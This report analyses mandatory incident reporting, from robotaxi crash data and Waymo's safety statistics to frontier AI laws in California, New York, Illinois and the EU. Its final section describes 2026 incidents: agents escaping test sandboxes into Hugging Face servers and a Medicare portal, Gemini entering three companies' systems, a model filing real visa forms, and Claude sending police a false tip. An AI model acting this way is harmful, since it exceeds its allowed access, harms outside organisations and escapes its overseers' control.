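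State rules of this kind may not last. NHTSA says a key principle of its automated vehicle policy is to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state requirements. A single national form would make the data easier to combine, but if federal rules overrode California's, the public could lose information that only the state collects.

### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

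Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, meeting the one-day deadline then in force. Its report described the collision but left out the dragging, which Cruise employees already knew about.

Cruise staff also met DMV officials that day and played them a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended before the car moved again, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing all the footage clearly, and that staff had relied on the video to show what had happened. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

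The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. The following year, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

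These penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines, and the DMV could withdraw them within weeks because Cruise needed the DMV's permission to operate.

The case is mixed evidence for mandatory reporting. Cruise had to report the crash, but its account was not honest, and a member of the public reading it could not have noticed the omission. However, there was also video of the crash, and several agencies were dealing with Cruise and could compare what it had told them. Once they had the full facts, the written report was evidence of an offence. Regulators would have found it much harder to punish Cruise for a misleading blog post.

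NHTSA still does not verify reports before it publishes them. Some commenters on the 2026 renewal wanted independent verification, but the agency replied that this would delay urgent information and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. That reasoning is sound for a first report due in five days but weaker for the final version, when there has been time to obtain the video.

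### Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo's safety claim is the most detailed that any company has based on compulsory crash reports. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, regardless of fault. Its Waymo Safety Impact page gives enough detail to reconstruct the calculation.

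To count injury crashes, Waymo uses its own reports under the Standing General Order that include an alleged injury to anyone involved. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car and those in which the car was legally parked, because police statistics would not include it as a crashed vehicle in either case. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes. Nearly half were rear-end crashes.

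The cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 183 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles.

Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from police-reported crashes and total traffic in the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense city centres have more crashes than quiet suburbs.

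NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68 to correct for this raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance that Waymo drove.

**The rate ratio.** This is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate:

0.67 ÷ 3.77 ≈ 0.18

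A ratio of 0.18 means that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile.

Crash counts vary by chance. If the underlying risk stayed the same, another 271 million miles might produce 170 injury crashes or 200. For an observed count of 183, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 157 to 212. Human drivers cover so many more miles that chance variation in their rate hardly matters. Dividing both ends of the interval by 1,024, the number of crashes expected at the human rate, gives a rate ratio between 0.15 and 0.21, or a reduction of 79% to 85%.

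That interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark or the correction, which could be larger. The reduction would be about 74% without the correction, and about 87% if half of human drivers' injury crashes went unreported. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate and that the true figure may vary by city.

Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed provide a useful check, because the comparison does not depend on anyone reporting an injury and Waymo does not adjust for unreported human crashes. Waymo's cars were in 0.29 such crashes per million miles, against 1.61 for human drivers, which is also a reduction of 82%.

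The 95% reduction that Waymo reports for crashes with a serious injury or death is based on far fewer crashes, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and classes a case as "unknown" if it cannot obtain one in time. Three more confirmed cases would double the count, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

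### Compulsory and voluntary inputs

| Input | Source | Must Waymo disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and airbag crashes | Waymo's reports to NHTSA | Yes |
| Driverless miles in each city | Waymo | No federal duty |
| Where in each city the cars drove | Waymo | No federal duty |
| Human crashes | State databases of police reports | Not applicable |
| Human mileage | Government traffic statistics | Not applicable |
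| Share of human injury crashes unreported | NHTSA estimate | Not applicable |

The crash count is the input Waymo would have most reason to understate, but the law requires Waymo to report it. Since June 2025 the order has not covered quite every crash with an alleged injury, although the company's page states that it does. For example, none of the reporting conditions applies if a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi, causes less than $1,000 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment. Such cases are probably rare, because a robotaxi's exposed sensors are expensive to repair, and Waymo may report them anyway. Even if its count missed one injury crash in five, the reduction would be 78%.

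Waymo (2025) shows that the company had to combine files from before and after the amendment to continue its statistics. This matters little for airbag crashes, which companies must report under both versions. But a trend in minor collisions would be unreliable, because the new damage threshold would account for part of any fall after June 2025.

The mileage figures come only from Waymo, but an error in them could not plausibly reverse the conclusion that its injury rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold for the two rates to match. For a robotaxi service with only a 10% advantage over human drivers, a modest overstatement could account for the whole difference.

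### What the insurers' study found

To check Waymo's record, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, whereas Waymo scales up the human figures to include unreported crashes. The researchers read the narrative of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case.

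The analysis excluded incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving and events that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. This left 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from all companies. It classed 159 of them (22%) as definitely or possibly worth reporting to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024.

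| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The study found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury reduction nearly matches Waymo's 82%, although both rates used to calculate it are less than half of Waymo's. The two methods handle unreported crashes in opposite ways but reached nearly the same ratio, so the correction is unlikely to explain the result.

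The injury finding rests on only 14 Waymo crashes, and another seven involved injuries of unknown severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes for Waymo, but adding none of the unknown cases for human drivers, would still give a 72% reduction. The judgments about police reporting are subjective, but they broadly match what happened. Police involvement appeared in 68% of the reports the researchers classed as clearly reportable and 16% of those they classed as not reportable.

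Results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds and 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS's benchmark for human drivers was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's was 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars operate. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes.

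Waymo has an advantage in injury crashes partly because nearly half of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside who could be hurt. This benefits the public, but it is not evidence of better driving. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it shows that the cars are safer than the traffic around them, but not necessarily safer than a sober, attentive driver.

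The rear-end figures are better evidence of the driving itself. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes.

Teoh and colleagues worked independently of Waymo but relied on data from the company, which wrote its own crash narratives and supplied its mileage figures. Waymo's claim is still far better supported than most statements about AI safety, because the crash reports were compulsory, the data on human drivers came from governments, and outside researchers reached a similar result by a different method.

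### Why other companies have no published rate

The researchers counted 41 police-reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, 38 of them in 2023, but could not repeat the IIHS calculation for Cruise because they had no comparable mileage. Other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. This leaves the public record open to selective reporting, since a company can choose to release its mileage only if its crash rate is good.

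IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system. The study itself recommends compulsory mileage reports, broken down by month, location and whether a human was supervising. It also recommends standard categories for damage and injuries, one main record per crash and a ban on withholding entire narratives. Without these changes, researchers will have to keep reading every narrative by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

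In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It said that the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. It also refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

The argument about purpose is reasonable, since a single strange crash can reveal a defect even without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The argument about burden is weak for mileage reporting. Robotaxi operators already know how far their cars drive, just as an AI company that had to register its deployments would know how many sessions it had served. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report on automated driving systems. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, the same time the agency allows for a full crash report, this would add 1,608 hours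 a year, or about 8%, to the present burden. Level 2 systems would be harder to include because some manufacturers cannot tell when drivers are using them.

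## Reporting duties in frontier AI law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed frontier AI laws that require companies to report to an authority. The United States has no federal equivalent. The reports mostly concern much more serious events than the crashes reported to NHTSA, some of which did little more than $1,000 of damage. The authority also generally keeps the reports confidential, while NHTSA publishes its crash reports. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm.

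### California's four kinds of incident

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

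The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
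- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

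Three of the four categories require actual harm, which excludes some alarming events. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the first category would not apply, no matter how dangerous the model was. Without explanation, the act uses a wider definition in its whistleblower protections, where a theft of weights that damages only property also counts.

The fourth category comes closest to covering near misses because it applies even if nobody was harmed, but the model must have deceived its developer. An agent that escaped through a badly configured network connection without hiding anything might not qualify, and neither would one that deceived only a customer. The company also has to judge whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and two companies could reasonably disagree about the same event.

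The act does not define "loss of control" either. On an ordinary reading, the term would not cover an AI medical scribe that invents a patient's drug use, or most cases in which a chatbot encourages self-harm. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but the act does not require it to review the definition of an incident.

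### How reporting works in California

A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. None of these would show how much people had used the model or how the company noticed the problem. The office could probably ask for more, since the act lists only what the office's reporting system must include.

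Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

Journalists and researchers cannot obtain any of these reports through California's public records law, because the legislature exempted them. The legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason while a weakness can still be exploited, but the exemption has no end date.

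From 1 January 2027, the act requires the office to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. For example, a reader might learn that the office had reviewed four incidents, but not which companies were responsible. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says the office is expected to publish the report.

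As with crash reports, a company that monitors its models poorly may never find an incident to report. SB 53 addresses this indirectly by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework, but the developer writes the framework and could make compliance easy by keeping its commitments vague.

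*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. It concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Public statements before and after release

Californians can learn more about a frontier model at its release than afterwards. A developer releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow,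 and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

No later report has to cover how the model behaved in use. However, large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

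This ban applies directly to only some safety claims. It covers a claim that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, but not a claim that a chatbot rarely gives bad medical advice. The Federal Trade Commission might pursue the second claim under consumer protection law because, according to Merken and Scarcella, its powers extend to companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems. In either case, an official would need evidence that the claim was false, and the company would usually hold that evidence.

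Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

### Faster reports in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same core template as California's law, with closely matching definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Reporting duties in both states begin on 1 January 2027. Both laws give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and keep California's 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent danger to life.

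The New York and Illinois laws also start the reporting period earlier. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed adopting California's 15-day deadline and requiring a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), state legislators got her to accept a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

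Suppose a company finds strong signs on 1 March that a model has deceived it to escape monitoring, and confirms this on 11 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on 4 March if the early signs were enough for a reasonable belief. In California, it would be due on 26 March if discovery means confirmation. Putting off the investigation could then delay the California deadline, but would help the company less in the other two states.

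New York developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting form has the same four required parts as California's. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, reproduces provisions that exempt the reports from public records requests and require an anonymized yearly summary from 2028. The summary must include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so New York's office could publish more than California's. A large developer that fails to report risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

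In Illinois, reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, lists the same maximum fines for Illinois as for New York. The state will produce aggregated information about the incidents it reviews, without trade secrets or security-sensitive details, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

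Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will take place every year from 2028 and, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, will assess compliance with the law. An auditor could therefore check whether a company had failed to report an incident. Neither of the other state laws requires anyone outside government to check this. The state can obtain the full audit report, and the company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

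A federal rule could eventually replace much of this state reporting. California's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as its own. Developers that choose to follow the designated standard would no longer have to report separately to California. New York has a similar option, but developers that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports.

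### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must track and document these incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

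A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is much lower than California's. The death of one user after a chatbot encouraged suicide could count, even though nobody had lost control of the model. Showing that the chatbot had contributed to the death would be difficult.

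Article 55 gives no deadline in days, but the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The cybersecurity category includes the theft of model weights, so a signatory would have to report a theft even if it injured nobody.

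The code also requires much more detail than California's form. Reports should cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the root cause and the company's response. They should also include any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. But the company sends this data only when it reports a serious incident, so near misses alone would not trigger a report, however many there were.

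A company that does not sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission in some other way that it does. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for a single violation. The Act requires officials to protect confidential information and does not require them to publish incident reports.

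### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety functions in machinery. These systems can be simple, and their providers are often not frontier developers. A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the product safety regulator) in the country where the incident happened.

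The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After becoming aware of the incident, the provider has at most two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

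The Act also imposes duties on deployers, the organizations that use these systems. An employer that identifies a serious incident with its hiring software must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. This reduces the detection problem that Ford had with BlueCruise, since the provider does not have to discover every incident itself. The American state laws impose no comparable duty on a business that uses a frontier model.

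Some providers already report incidents under other EU laws. With medical devices, for example, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they must already report injuries and deaths under device rules.

Companies have had to prepare for Article 73's reporting duty while the guidance and the dates were changing. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice from that September, came with a draft reporting form and draft guidance that included practical examples. The Commission accepted comments until 7 November and said the duty would apply from August 2026.

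The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems beyond that date. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Article 73 should therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. Member states will set the penalties for failing to report.

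### The voluntary federal practices

US federal agencies have defined AI incidents more broadly than any of the three states, but only in voluntary guidance. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, and it uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

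Under the guidance, a control incident happens when "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent undermine the rules, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. These limits can be implicit, so a company could not dismiss an incident just because it never wrote the rule down. An incident counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

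"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. An unauthorized payment that an agent makes on its own could be a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the incident. If the agent makes the same payment because a criminal hid instructions in a web page, the agencies would not treat the agent's behavior as the primary cause. That payment may still be a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target.

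A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. If an agent tried to send a customer list to a stranger and a filter stopped it, that would probably count. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a separate report of a near miss.

The agencies want companies to set their own criteria for incidents and near misses and score their severity. They list common severity scores as future work, so for now one company may rate an action "significant" that another would call a minor fault. The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

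*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Companies should also keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyze the root cause. These records could show which safeguards failed and which caught the problem. Public sources on agent failures seldom include this information.

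Candid reports would also be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out, so they carry the same legal risk that discourages voluntary reporting. GovAI, a research organization, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, honest reports. California partly protects reports by exempting them from public records requests, but SB 53 does not bar anyone from using them in court.

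### White House demands and bills in Congress

The White House has been firmer than the three agencies. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models, the administration's Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

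Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports, so a company that ignored this demand might displease the government but would face no statutory fine for nondisclosure. The federal system is also unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing as future work.

Some members of Congress want to make disclosure compulsory. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require AI companies to tell the government when a model behaves dangerously, for example by trying to escape human oversight. The bill could cover many events that companies do not have to report under SB 53, because it would require reports of dangerous behavior even when no one is injured. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm.

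In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of problems the companies had not reported. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

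### Exposure data and public access

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public information on incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
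| Illinois SB 315 | Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Aggregated summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Article 55 and code | Serious incident | 2–15 days | AI Office | None required | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Article 73 | Serious incident | 2–15 days | National authority | None required | Set by each member state |
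| US federal practices | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | Whatever the company shares | None |

A single serious event triggers each compulsory duty in the table, and none requires the company to report how much its system was used. The closest requirement is in a separate provision, Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetimes. This could include data on how much the systems are used, but providers do not have to send it with their incident reports. The Commission can also consider a general-purpose model's number of users when deciding whether it has systemic risk, but this is for classifying the model, not calculating an incident rate.

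Suppose California's first yearly summary lists two incidents and the second lists four. If the underlying frequency had stayed the same, at least four of the six incidents would still fall in the second year about 34% of the time by chance. If use of frontier models had tripled, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by a third. A reader could not tell from the summaries whether either of these had happened.

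Emergency agencies have less need for data on how much an AI system is used. Officials responding to a stolen model or an attempted biological attack need to know what happened and who is in danger, and they can act on a single report without usage data. NHTSA made a similar argument when it declined to collect mileage. But reports designed for emergencies cannot show whether a company's systems cause harm as rarely as it claims.

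None of these laws lets the public read individual incident reports either. An older Securities and Exchange Commission rule does in a narrow set of cases, by requiring listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business.

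That rule would rarely cover an agent that broke into someone else's computers. The victim might have to disclose the attack if it was a listed company, but the agent's developer might not, because its own systems had not been compromised. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, would be subject to the rule once listed.

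## The agent incidents of 2026 and who was told

The main agent incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models, not while customers were using them. The agents still reached outside organizations, and only one of those organizations is known to have noticed an intrusion by itself. How soon outsiders learn of such an incident depends on how long the developer takes to detect it, how long it then takes for those affected to be notified, and how long after that the incident is made public.

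### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The tests ran on isolated virtual computers that should have had no open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped these computers and, from 11 July, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

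The agents obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site, according to The Record.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and staff made the connection the next day. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

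By this account, detection took eight days. But an agent had first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and by the end of the month an internal team had noticed such access and messages between agents. In early July the agents overloaded an internal software server, and the security team opened an incident. The people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed.

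If the count starts on 26 May, the alert of 19 July came after 54 days instead of eight. Somebody at OpenAI had already seen the warning signs, so most of that time was lost to a failure to escalate them rather than a failure to detect them. A reporting law that starts its deadline at "discovery" would have to specify whether one team's observation counts as discovery by the company.

### The Australian Medicare portal

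Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information.

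OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

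Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long, though it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September.

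OpenAI told Hugging Face within about two days of the alert, while its own investigation was far from complete, but took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating, whereas Services Australia did not know anything had happened.

### Gemini and the shared contractor

In May, Google's Gemini model entered protected systems at three companies during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model mistook the companies' websites for part of the test and stopped when it identified them as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model retrieved no information.

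Irregular told Google about the incident in late July. Adkins said Google made sure the three companies knew, but did not say when. The public learned of it on 18 September from The Wall Street Journal, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google had decided that the incident did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

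The same problem at Irregular had affected other AI companies, and the firm says it notified all of them in late July. Anthropic published its first three cases on 30 July and Meta disclosed one in August, but Google disclosed its case only after a newspaper asked. The companies used the same contractor and heard from it at about the same time, so it was mostly Google's choice to disclose seven weeks after Anthropic. Google could argue that its case was milder because Gemini took nothing, but outsiders could not judge that until September.

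### Visa applications and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases. In one, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed one application in May and 19 in August, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. All were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them.

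In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the page's tip form to tell Philadelphia police that it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

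Anthropic said its Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, dated 18 July. Police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Hoefer notes that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

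### Comparing the delays

In the table, an incident counts as detected when the developer learned of it. For the Hugging Face incident, the publication delay ends with OpenAI's own announcement. The ranges allow for dates that sources give only as a month or part of a month.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | First made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1–2 days | 1 day at most | Hugging Face |
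| Medicare portal | 54 days at most | 29 days at least | 14 days | Australian government |
| Gemini | 7–13 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | The Wall Street Journal |
| Police tip | 9–11 weeks | Under 3 weeks | 8 days at most | Anthropic |

In every case except the Hugging Face one, the developers took weeks or months to detect what their agents had done. Reporting deadlines would not have shortened this delay, because they start only when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the event. The report would also have gone to a financial regulator in New York, not to Services Australia.

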